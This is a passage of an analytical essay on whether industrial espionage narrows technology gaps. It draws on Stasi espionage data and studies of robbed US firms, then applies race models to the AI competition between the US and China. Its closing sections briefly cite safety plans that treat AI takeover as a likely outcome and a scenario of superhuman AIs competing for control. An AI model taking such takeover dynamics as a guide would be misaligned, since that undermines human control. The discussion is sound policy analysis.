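They then measured each sector's total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. Economists often use TFP to measure technology. Its growth is roughly the growth in output per worker minus a third of the growth in capital per worker. If output per worker rises by 5 per cent and capital per worker by 6 per cent, TFP rises by about 3 per cent. East Germany's official statistics were unreliable, so the economists used figures that another researcher had reconstructed from unpublished internal records.

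### The regression

Glitz and Meyersson's main equation relates stolen information to later changes in the productivity gap:

ΔG = ρ(S/Y) + ηP + θG + λ + π + ε

G is the gap in one sector, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP. ΔG is the change in that gap over the next three years. S is the number of items about the sector that the Stasi received in the previous three years, and Y is the sector's East German output in millions of euros. P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications relative to output, a rough measure of their own research. λ and π allow for fixed differences between sectors and between years, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained.

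The most important number is ρ, which is negative if more stolen information now means a smaller gap later. Glitz and Meyersson estimated it at −0.049, with a standard error of 0.013. A typical difference in the flow of information (one standard deviation) was 1.4 items per million euros of output. An increase of that size reduced G by about 0.069 (1.4 × 0.049), so the ratio of West to East German productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent. Leaving out electronics, the Stasi's favourite target, changed the estimate only to −0.043.

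The result is weaker when measured over one-year changes instead of three-year ones. The estimate shrinks to −0.031, and on the economists' more cautious statistical test, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of seeing an effect this large even if espionage did nothing. This may be because factories needed more than a year to use what they received.

### Testing for cause and effect

A link between stolen information and productivity does not prove that one caused the other. The Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that East Germany already expected to improve. It might also have concentrated on industries that were falling behind, which would make espionage look less useful than it was.

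To deal with this problem, Glitz and Meyersson used instruments, which are sources of variation in the flow of information that should be unrelated to an industry's prospects. For one instrument, they predicted later flows from the industries covered by informants who were already active in 1970, because the Stasi had placed those informants before it could know which industries would do well later. This gave an estimate of −0.066.

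The other instrument was based on productive informants who stopped reporting. Many probably retired or changed jobs, which reduced the flow of information for reasons unrelated to East German industry. The estimate was −0.121, but this method is less reliable because West German counterintelligence might have caught more spies in industries where the West was about to advance. That would make the loss of informants look more damaging than it was. Neither estimate differed from the original by more than chance could explain, so the economists kept the smallest of the three.

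They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis for the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries. East Germany did not share its secrets with these countries, so its spying should not have helped them. They found no statistically significant effect in 17 of the countries and a weak one in the opposite direction in Luxembourg. Among 18 countries, one or two such results are expected by chance.

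The placebo test does not rule out an effect in the 18 countries as large as East Germany's. Their combined estimate was −0.015, with a standard error of 0.022, so the margin of error includes East Germany's comparable estimate of −0.038. The instruments are therefore better evidence than the placebo test that espionage caused the improvement.

### Three figures for the same gain

The final version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, American Economic Review, 2020) concluded that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as relative productivity being about 15 per cent higher with espionage. The two figures are consistent, because a rise from 86.7 to 100 is about 15 per cent.

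The 2017 working paper gave a smaller figure, which it confusingly described as 6.3 percentage points. The figure is a percentage change in the ratio of West German to East German productivity. That ratio was 2.89 in 1989, and without espionage it would have been 6.3 per cent larger, or about 3.07. The productivity gap would then have been 207 per cent instead of 189 per cent, a difference of 18 percentage points.

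The table puts both results on the same scale. The last row applies the published percentage to the 1989 level in the working paper.

| | East German productivity in 1989 (West Germany = 100) |
|---|---|
| Actual level | 34.6 |
| Without espionage, 2017 working paper | 32.6 |
| Without espionage, 2020 published result | 30.0 |

The published gain is more than twice the working paper's, although the estimated effect of a given amount of information hardly changed. According to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a typical increase in information narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 points in the published version, compared with 6.9 in the working paper. Most of the revision therefore probably came from how the economists simulated an East Germany without spies. The published figure is the better one to cite, but it depends heavily on that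 simulation. In either version, East Germany had about a third of West Germany's productivity after two decades of successful spying.

In electronics the gain was larger, but East Germany still fell further behind. The working paper puts the gap in that sector at 376 per cent in 1972 and 416 per cent in 1989, and estimates that it would have reached 562 per cent without espionage. When a field advances quickly, a country that is behind may need a constant supply of stolen technology just to fall behind more slowly.

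### Whether the gain lasted

In the working paper's estimates for East Germany alone, each item per million euros of output raised productivity by about 2.7 per cent over three years. The benefit then faded, because a sector with higher productivity had less left to catch up on and so grew more slowly. This removed 49.8 per cent of any advantage every three years.

With the average flow of 1.52 items, East Germany gained 0.027 × 1.52, or about 0.041, in each three-year period. The advantage stopped growing when the loss equalled the gain, at 0.041 ÷ 0.498, or about 0.083. This matches the economists' simulation in which East German companies do not respond to the loss of stolen technology by doing more research. If the spying had stopped, about half the advantage would have disappeared in three years and three-quarters in six.

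On these estimates, espionage gave East Germany a series of one-off gains that faded, but did not permanently speed up its progress. The gains may have faded more slowly than estimated, because errors in measuring productivity can make an advantage seem to disappear faster than it does. The pattern still resembles distillation, which helps a follower only while it keeps getting new answers from the leader's model.

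### Which information helped

From 1980 the Stasi graded many items of intelligence from one to five. Only 2.8 per cent of the graded items received the top grade, "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect in the working paper's estimates. After the economists filled in missing grades using each informant's record, they estimated that a top-grade item had about 70 times the average effect of items across the whole database. Items graded "valuable" or "average" made up about 90 per cent of those graded and had no detectable effect.

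The grades were an imperfect guide, since items the Stasi considered poor also seemed to help a little. But the main result suggests that the quantity of stolen material is a weak indicator of its value. Linwei Ding took 14,000 pages from Google, more than Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project, and built nothing from them. A single page explaining why an important training run failed could be more useful to an AI laboratory.

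A state that steals research still has to find the useful parts. In the late 1980s the Stasi typically took about four months to grade an item of stolen material. That delay mattered little when East Germany was many years behind, but it would use up most of a four-to-six-month lag. A state stealing AI research today would have to sort what it took much faster, perhaps with the help of AI.

Espionage also helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany's level. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the starting gap. The effect of an additional item was −0.388 in the group with the smallest gap, then −0.128, −0.065 and −0.032 as the gap widened, and the last was too small to distinguish from zero. The economists argue that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use what they received, which fits Cohen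 and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity.

This evidence suggests that China's best AI laboratories, which are close to the frontier, should gain a lot from each stolen item. But the East German figures measure how much each item raised productivity rather than how much time it saved, and a laboratory only five months behind has little time to make up.

### The cost to East Germany's own research

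East German sectors that received more information stolen by the Stasi later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper, a typical increase in this information reduced patent applications by about 0.16 per million euros of output, roughly half the East German average. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect on productivity, and patents are an incomplete measure of research. The decline still suggests that companies did less research of their own when the Stasi could supply the results.

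The historian Kristie Macrakis studied the Stasi's files and judged its whole programme of stealing technology a failure. In *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), she argued that the secrecy espionage requires conflicts with the openness successful science needs. In her view, the more East Germany spent on stealing technology, the less able it became to develop its own.

Glitz and Meyersson agreed that East Germany's own research had suffered but considered the programme a success. They estimated that it added about €4.6 billion to East German output in 1988, and in the published version they raised the benefit to roughly €10 billion a year. According to its last head, the foreign intelligence service spent only about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year on operations. The return was smaller than these figures imply, because the extra output in any one year depended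 on information from several earlier years.

Glitz and Meyersson asked whether East Germany produced more than it would have without spies, and found fairly strong evidence that it did. Macrakis considered a different question, whether espionage made the country good at science and technology, and the fall in patents supports her view that it did not. East German companies lost their source of stolen technology when Germany reunified in 1990, and then had to compete with Western companies that had decades of research experience.

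Macrakis's question matters more for AI, because a country that wants to overtake the leader needs its own research. Glitz and Meyersson measured factory productivity rather than the pace of laboratory discoveries. Their only measure of research is the number of patents, which fell in East Germany.

China's leading AI companies have stronger reasons to keep doing research than East Germany's state companies had. They compete with one another, and none can count on an intelligence service to supply its next method. They also publish much of their work, which attracts users and lets other laboratories improve on it. The danger Macrakis described would be greater in a secret national project, where researchers could wait for the next stolen result and could not openly discuss those they had.

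## What theft does to the firms that are robbed

Theft can also narrow a technological gap by slowing the leader down. A company whose secrets are stolen may lose customers to a cheaper copy and then have less money for research. If enough leading companies cut back on research, the frontier would advance more slowly.

Advocates of tougher protection often cite Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company. Lyons (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that hackers linked to China's military had access to Nortel's systems for nearly a decade and took research plans, designs and business strategy. Over the same period Huawei grew from a marginal company into a world leader, and in 2009 Nortel filed for bankruptcy. The timing fits the claim that theft ruined Nortel, but companies fail for many reasons, and Huawei might have grown without Nortel's files.

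Estimates of the total cost to the United States are no more reliable. CNAS (2018) cited an estimate of $225 billion to $600 billion a year for Chinese theft of intellectual property, including counterfeiting and piracy. Another put the theft of trade secrets at 1 to 3 per cent of national income. According to *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, the second estimate is based on rough guesses about the scale of other crimes, such as drug trafficking and corruption, rather than on known thefts.

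### A study of 164 attempts

In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2025), the economists Andrew Kao and Karthik Tadepalli compared robbed companies with similar ones that had escaped theft. They used court records, government announcements, news articles and security companies' reports to identify 164 attempts to steal secrets from American firms for foreign beneficiaries. They attributed 129 of these, or 79 per cent, to China. Many of the beneficiaries were private companies, so the results cover more than state espionage.

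The researchers counted 126 of the 164 attempts as successful because the information reached someone who could benefit from it. In one, a manager at the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. The other 38 failed. In one of those, David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, downloaded its secrets before moving to a rival's Shanghai office, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them.

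Financial data were available for 108 of the victims, all of them listed companies or their subsidiaries. In over half the cases, the victim was among the three largest listed companies in its industry. Semiconductor makers were the most frequent victims, with ten incidents. Paint makers had five, and software and data-processing companies had three.

### The comparison with other firms

In March 2026 the economists issued a revised draft under the same title. In it, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) estimate the effect of theft with this equation:

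y = Σ γₖDₖ + α + β + ε

Here y is the natural logarithm of a firm's revenue, or of its research spending, in a given year. The variable Dₖ is one if the theft began k years earlier and zero otherwise, with k running from −4 (four years before the theft) to 10. The term α accounts for lasting differences between firms, β accounts for anything that affects a whole industry in a particular year, such as a recession, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

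The key numbers, γₖ, measure how far a robbed firm has diverged from the rest of its industry k years after the theft. If the typical firm's revenue doubles from $100 million to $200 million in five years, while a robbed firm's rises from $100 million to $120 million, the equation shows a 40 per cent loss even though the robbed firm has grown.

Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue at robbed firms was about 40 per cent lower within five years after the theft began, and stayed lower for the rest of the period they studied. Before the theft, these firms had followed the same path as others in their industries. Research spending fell by a similar amount, but more gradually, and the estimates are less precise. Profit margins showed no clear change, so robbed firms seem to have become smaller without earning less on each sale.

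### How firm the estimates are

Failed attempts help test whether thieves tend to choose firms that are about to decline, because such firms should do badly even when the theft fails. The table shows the economists' average effects over all the years after an attempt, converted into percentages, with 95 per cent margins of error in brackets. The averages are smaller than 40 per cent because they include the first years, when the losses were still building up.

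| | After a successful theft | After a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −24% (−35% to −11%) | −5% (−24% to +20%) |
| Research spending | −16% (−32% to +4%) | 0% (−22% to +28%) |

Failed attempts had no measurable effect, but there were so few of them that the margins of error are wide enough to include a fall in revenue as large as the average fall after successful thefts.

Kao and Tadepalli say they can reject the hypothesis that successful and failed theft attempts had the same effect on revenue. Their p-value of 0.0028 would mean that, if the effects were the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a thousand. However, that figure matches a different test, of whether both effects are zero, as do the three other p-values they give for this comparison. If the two estimates are independent, the published standard errors imply a p-value of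 about 0.11 for the difference in revenue. The evidence that successful theft does more harm than a failed attempt is therefore only suggestive.

The evidence on research is weaker still. Even after successful thefts, the margin of error for the average effect on research spending includes zero. The 40 per cent fall may be real, but it is not established.

The sample also includes only thefts that somebody detected and disclosed. A company is more likely to call the FBI about a theft that is costing it customers than about one that makes no difference, so the sample would make the average theft look more harmful than it is. Badly run firms may also be both easier to rob and more likely to decline, as Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge. They found no significant differences between the two groups of victims before the attempts, but small groups can differ in ways that such a check misses.

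Share prices are more reassuring. Searle and Vivian (2021), in *Surprisingly Small*, examined 103 American criminal cases over stolen trade secrets, about half of them with a foreign beneficiary. On average, the victim's share price moved by less than half a per cent around the announcement, after allowing for market movements. Companies can use stolen technology more easily than individuals can, and in the seven cases where a company was among the accused, the share price fell by 6 to 7 per cent. Searle and Vivian also cite AMSC, a wind-turbine technology company that, according to prosecutors, lost almost 700 jobs and more than $1 billion in market value after the Chinese company Sinovel stole its technology.

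These results may not contradict Kao and Tadepalli's. The public usually learned of a theft more than two years after it began, and Kao and Tadepalli found that victims' shares had by then already lost 20 to 30 per cent relative to what the market would predict. Investors learn little from an announcement if they have already seen sales fall. Still, the contrast is a reason to treat the 40 per cent loss as a possible effect of serious thefts, not the normal result of any theft.

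### Exports from the targeted industries

American competitors could gain what a robbed firm loses, leaving the country no worse off. Kao and Tadepalli therefore also studied exports, comparing types of product that Chinese espionage had targeted with closely related types that it had not.

In the December draft, the economists estimated that American exports of the targeted products fell by 60 per cent over ten years. The March draft gives 40 per cent for the same list of incidents, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on the method. The lower figure is better to cite, but it is still surprisingly large. If the robbed firms supplied half of an industry's exports and lost 40 per cent of them, while other firms' exports held steady, the industry's exports would fall by only 20 per cent. The economists reply that thieves targeted many industries repeatedly, and that a large firm may lose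 proportionally more in the targeted product than across its whole business.

Chinese exports of the same products fell at first and later recovered, with no net gain, and worldwide exports of them fell by about 10 per cent. This counts against the simple view that theft transfers an advantage from the victim to the thief. If Chinese firms had taken over the victims' position in world markets, their exports should have risen as American exports fell.

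The Chinese result is hard to interpret because Chinese exports rose in industries where espionage had failed. Taken literally, the comparison implies that successful theft reduced Chinese exports, and it is hard to see why it would. Other differences between the industries may explain the result. A third of the product types in the analysis of failed attempts also appear in the analysis of successful ones, which makes the comparison even less clear.

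Export figures can also leave out much of what a thief gains. A Chinese company that uses stolen technology to replace imports will sell more at home without exporting anything. The robbed firms' sales to China had fallen by about 60 per cent after five years, which is some sign of this, although their sales in the United States fell by as much. Cheap copies may also push prices down. If a product's price falls from $10 to $6 and worldwide sales rise from 100 units to 120, the value of sales drops from $1,000 to $720 even though buyers are better off.

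Exports are an even poorer measure of a rival's research, so the export figures are weak evidence of whether theft speeds it up. A laboratory can learn a great deal from stolen results years before it has anything to sell, and an army that copies a weapon for its own use may never export it. In AI, a foreign company that downloads a free Chinese model and runs it on its own computers adds nothing to China's recorded exports.

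### Whether AI developers would lose as much

Kao and Tadepalli's average may not apply to AI, because the damage varied greatly between industries. The loss of revenue was greatest in industries that spent relatively little on research. The economists think stolen technology matters more where a few established techniques stay valuable for a long time. Where firms spend heavily on research, a stolen technique might soon have become obsolete anyway. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as thinner profit margins in the low-research industries.

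Robbed firms cut research spending only in the less concentrated industries. The economists suggest that a leading firm in a concentrated industry still earns enough after a theft to keep paying for research. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so four equal firms give 2,500 and ten give 1,000.

Frontier AI developers spend very heavily on research, and only a few companies make the most capable models. Both facts suggest that a leading AI developer would suffer less from theft than the average victim. This is consistent with how quickly a stolen model loses its advantage.

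This conclusion is tentative for three reasons. Searle and Vivian found some evidence of the opposite pattern, with share prices reacting worse at firms that spent at least a tenth of their revenue on research than at other firms, though the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. The market for models that are merely good enough is much less concentrated than the market for the best ones, because many Chinese developers supply it. A company that funds research with investors' money may not have the profits that protect research budgets in other concentrated industries.

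The financial data cover listed companies between 1995 and 2024, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout that period.

### The return on American investment in AI

Cheap copies could reduce research even if no developer loses existing sales, because they make future models look less profitable. *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), published by The Free Press and also by CNAS, makes this argument about distillation. American companies are spending roughly $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and computing power, expecting each advance to earn enough to pay for the next. According to the article, Chinese models built partly on copied answers undermine that expectation.

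The argument is sound in principle. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a cheap equivalent appears. If the equivalent takes 12 months to appear, the developer makes a profit of $2 billion. If copying brings it forward by three months, the developer loses $1 billion. A fairly small change in that delay can therefore determine whether a project is worth starting.

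*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation Incentives* provides some evidence that weaker protection discourages research. It examines American suppliers whose foreign customers came under US sanctions, which weakened the suppliers' intellectual property rights abroad. The suppliers cut research spending by 20 per cent. But the sanctions also reduced their sales, which alone might explain much of the cut.

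AI spending so far shows no sign of a similar retreat. The $700 billion is for the same year in which American developers disclosed the large distillation campaigns. In November 2026, Axios reported that business investment driven by the AI build-out had helped raise the official estimate of American economic growth in the third quarter.

This does not refute the argument, because spending might have been higher without the copying. Companies also plan data centres years ahead, and in Kao and Tadepalli's study the largest cuts in research came long after the theft. The $700 billion is also a poor measure of how much companies expect to earn from their own models. The owner of a data centre can rent it to customers who run Chinese models, so copying may hurt a model's developer much more than the data centre's owner.

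Some of the competition would exist without copying. Lohn told the congressional commission that cheap Chinese models undercut American AI services, but also that large American companies choose these models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to an outside developer. The loss from copying is the difference between what American developers earn now and what they would earn if the Chinese models had been built without copying, and nobody has measured it.

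### The cost of secrecy

A company can make theft harder by letting fewer employees see each piece of work, but this slows its own research even when it prevents theft. In a laboratory with ten teams, for example, each team might discover one dead end a year that every other team would otherwise spend a week exploring. If the teams share their results, they avoid 90 weeks of wasted work, about 17 per cent of the 520 weeks they work in a year. Strict secrecy between teams would lose this saving. The example is invented, and real teams overlap less.

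Legal protection for secrets can also have drawbacks. Courts in some American states let an employer stop an inventor from joining a rival if the inventor would inevitably disclose the employer's secrets. Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, compared inventors in states that strengthened this protection with inventors elsewhere, and found that stronger protection reduced innovation. They suggest that inventors who cannot easily move have less reason to impress other employers.

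Kao and Tadepalli expected robbed firms to become more secretive but found that they did not generally share less knowledge. The firms were 20 to 30 per cent less likely to file patents, but this seems to reflect their smaller size, since they did not file fewer patents per dollar of research spending. They continued to work with inventors in China, and Chinese firms cited their patents as often as before. An index combining five measures of openness showed at most a very small decline.

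The economists offer several explanations. Managers may play down a theft to protect their careers or the share price, or may believe their lead is too large to lose. A firm that knew thieves were targeting its industry may already have taken suitable precautions.

The average could also hide large differences between firms. *The Effects of Foreign IP Theft on U.S. Firms and Innovation* (Glennon, Gross and Sheer, 2021) found that every firm seemed to respond in its own way. If half of the victims hired fewer foreign researchers and the other half hired more, the average would show no change.

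Kao and Tadepalli's measures also concern a firm's hiring and its dealings with outsiders, not which employees can open which files. For an AI laboratory, limits on that access are probably the most important precaution and the most likely to slow research. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary companies do not close themselves off after a theft, but it provides little evidence of how much a frontier developer would lose by tightening security.

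### Screening staff and losing talent

Companies and governments can also screen the people who have access to secrets. Spies are rare, so even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent people. If five of a laboratory's 5,000 employees are spies, and a test catches 80 per cent of spies but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, it will flag four spies and about 100 innocent employees. If the laboratory removes everyone the test flags, it loses about 25 innocent employees for each spy it removes, and one spy remains.

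The test becomes unfair as well as inaccurate if it counts a person's ancestry as a warning sign. The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute the theft of technology for China's benefit, focusing particularly on universities. By 2021 it had brought more than 70 cases. In some, prosecutors had no direct evidence that anyone had passed on technology, and instead charged researchers with grant fraud or failing to disclose links to China.

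Civil rights groups accused the programme of singling out Asian-American scientists, and critics warned that it was scaring researchers away from legitimate collaboration. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, cited by Kao and Tadepalli, found that 88 per cent of the defendants it counted were of Chinese heritage. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT professor. A month later the department replaced the programme with a broader strategy that did not single out China by name.

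Private companies do not appear to have followed the government's example. Kao and Tadepalli found that robbed firms kept hiring Chinese graduates with advanced degrees in science and engineering at the same rate relative to revenue. The number of Asian scientists at these firms fell by 50 per cent within five years, compared with 30 per cent for other scientists, but the difference was only marginally significant. Staff reviews showed no decline in employees' ratings of how inclusive the firms were. The economists think Asian scientists probably left because they had better offers elsewhere, though they accept that reviews might miss subtle discrimination.

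When a country drives researchers away, a rival can gain knowledge that it could not have obtained from stolen files. Lohn told the commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China recruit, and he recommended visa programmes to attract and keep such people. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had worked on American military research. The United States deported him on security grounds in 1955, after accusations of disloyalty that it never proved. He took experience and judgement to China as well as technical information, and went on to lead the development of its missiles. China might have built missiles without him, and nobody can say how many years he saved it.

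## How a smaller lead changes the pace of a race

A theft can bring a follower closer to the leader without changing how fast the frontier moves. Suppose a leader at 100 points and a follower at 94 both improve by one point a month. If the follower steals something worth four points, its lag falls from six months to two. A year later the leader, and therefore the frontier, is at 112 points, as it would have been without the theft.

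A smaller lead changes how fast the frontier advances only if the follower makes new discoveries or the leader changes its behaviour. A follower that skips six months of experiments can spend that compute on new ones. If it publishes its findings, the leader can use them too, as developers elsewhere have used DeepSeek's methods. A secret government laboratory would advance the frontier only if it overtook the leader, because nobody else could build on its results.

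### What the leader might do

A leader that sees a rival getting closer can speed up, for instance by moving staff from safety testing to the next model. If it raises its speed to 1.25 points a month, the frontier reaches 115 after a year instead of 112.

The leader can also invest less, because its lead has become less valuable. The fall in research spending at robbed firms, though uncertain, is consistent with this. If the leader slows to 0.75 points a month, it reaches only 109 after a year. The follower, which was two points behind after the theft, draws level after eight months and ends the year ahead, at 110. Without the theft, it would have reached 106. A close follower therefore limits how much the frontier slows when the leader cuts back.

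More secrecy may protect what remains of the lead, but it also slows the leader's research if teams cannot share results. The leader could also seek an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap. Theft could spoil such a bargain, because a laggard that can steal the discoveries has less reason to give anything up for them.

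### A race that the smallest edge decides

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the choice between speed and safety, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, ability matters more than skipping precautions.

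A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is larger) without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

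With a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 per cent. If the theft also angers the leader's side and both sides' enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 80 per cent. The leader wins in all three cases, but has to be less careful each time to do so.

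Teams behave differently when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one of n such teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, lowering safety adds ε to the risk. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

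The table gives the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 1.5.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams do not know how capable they or their rivals are, because teams take the largest risks when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close. Espionage reduces this ignorance, since a state that steals a rival's files also learns how far that rival has got. In this model, theft therefore tends to raise the risk by informing rivals, narrowing the gap between them and, if someone discovers it, making them more hostile.

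The model does not include time, so it cannot be used to calculate how many months sooner the AI would arrive. But teams in the model get ahead by giving up safety, which implies that a smaller lead makes the race faster as well as more dangerous.

### When a close race is safer

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In their model, two states move up through three levels of knowledge about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology, and it can choose a more or less powerful version. A more powerful version improves the state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides. A state that knows more can use the same version more safely, and at the highest level of knowledge it runs no risk.

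A laggard that still has a chance of winning can be dangerous. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits, and values victory at 0, defeat at −e and disaster at −1. A hasty attempt wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise ends in defeat. In this simplified version of the model, the attempt is worthwhile if e(w + d) is greater than d. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster and a 30 per cent chance of winning, the laggard makes the attempt whenever e is above 0.25. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 1 per cent, with the same risk of disaster, it makes the attempt only when e is above 0.91.

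A hostile laggard that catches up has less reason to gamble, because it can use the same version of the technology with a smaller risk of disaster, or wait in the hope of mastering it first. According to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk therefore falls when a capable and highly hostile laggard catches up. The risk rises if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, because the laggard previously thought the technology too risky to use.

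Theft can raise or lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues considered a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. Hostile rivals with equal knowledge would take fewer risks than if one were behind. But weak laggards would become strong enough to gamble, and a state with a temporary advantage would have a reason to use it quickly. Even stolen safety research could increase the overall risk, because states that had held back a dangerous version may start to use it once it becomes somewhat safer.

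### Which model fits AI better

The two models differ most in how the race ends. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest scorer always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. With full information, all the danger then comes from the safety the leader gives up to stay ahead. Stafford and colleagues assumed that either state might win in any period, even from behind, and that a laggard's failed attempt can ruin both.

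In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied races between these extremes. Luck decides part of the outcome, so a small lead might give a team a 55 per cent chance of winning instead of a certain victory. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves the chance of winning by more, because teams then gain more by cutting corners.

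In an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the same researchers called Armstrong and colleagues' two assumptions extreme. AI developers can make progress by using more compute or by improving their algorithms in different ways, and nobody knows in advance which approach will work. When luck matters enough, it is often safer for rivals to know each other's positions, because they compete less when they find they are far apart. The researchers also found that the risk rises if a loser's AI can do harm too, partly because each side is then tempted to rely on the other to take precautions.

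On these points Stafford and colleagues' model fits today's AI better. A lead of a few weeks does not decide the winner while customers can choose among many AI systems, and a system six months behind can still help someone attack computer systems. But Armstrong and colleagues' rule would become more realistic if the first superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, let its owner stop everyone else.

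Theft does not necessarily make the AI race safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard becomes more careful because it has gained knowledge that lets it use the same technology at less risk. Stolen weights bring capability without that knowledge. Stealing methods and safety research is closer to the catching up that the model describes. The model also compares only a tie with a gap, so it offers little guidance about a theft that cuts a lag from six months to two.

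### The lead as time for safety work

A leader can use its lead for safety work, such as testing whether a model does what its developers intend and correcting it when it does not. With a six-month lead, it can stop improving its models for up to six months before the follower passes it. If a theft cuts the lead to two months, the leader can stop for only two. If it slows to half speed instead of stopping, a six-month lead would last a year and a two-month lead would last four months.

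This assumes that the leader knows its lead. Suppose it plans a five-month pause, keeping one month in reserve, but does not know that a theft has already cut its lead to two months. The follower passes it after two months and is three months ahead when the pause ends. The leader has done its safety work, but the most capable model now belongs to a developer that may have done none. If the leader had known about the theft, it might have paused for two months or not at all. A leader that wrongly believes such a theft has happened gives up four months of safety work unnecessarily.

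Aschenbrenner thought developers' ability to keep superintelligence under control might depend on the length of their lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that developers might need to delay by six months at a critical moment, when AI was rapidly improving AI. He thought a lead of two months, unlike one of two years, would leave no margin for safety.

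Other plans start from leads of a similar size. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described what developers could do with different amounts of time. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years and US government action one to three, while a company acting alone might have two to nine months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a rough draft of a safety plan, assumes a lead of one to 12 months. The leading company would use most of it for a pause and save the rest for the work that follows. Even then, according to the draft, an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, so a six-month lead would hardly be comfortable even if nothing were stolen.

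The same draft describes a case in which slowing down has almost no downside. If China's progress came mainly from leaked American models and algorithms, Chinese developers would slow down when American ones did. A follower that only copies can catch up with a leader that has paused, but it cannot pass it, because there is nothing new to copy. This doesn't fully describe China's leading laboratories, which do substantial research of their own, but the more a follower depends on theft, the less the leader loses by pausing.

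How long a developer can pause without losing its lead depends on its nearest rival, which may be in the same country. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) modifies the AI 2027 scenario to give OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind. If theft cut China's lag from six months to two, it would not shorten the pause OpenBrain could take alone, because its American competitors would still catch up first. It would shorten a pause that all the American companies agreed to take together, since China's lag would then set the limit.

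### Whether theft makes a national race self-defeating

Some Americans want their government to lead a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. On these assumptions, a rival that was falling behind would have strong reason to steal the American work or stop it by force.

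If a rival can steal the American programme's research, the programme pays for work that helps both sides and loses the lead it was meant to create. If the rival cannot, it may attack the data centres before the programme succeeds. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would put off talented staff and concentrate the work in a few places, which would make a single attack more effective. They cite a war game in which players who were behind in the race regularly resorted to direct military conflict, although a game is weak evidence of what governments would do.

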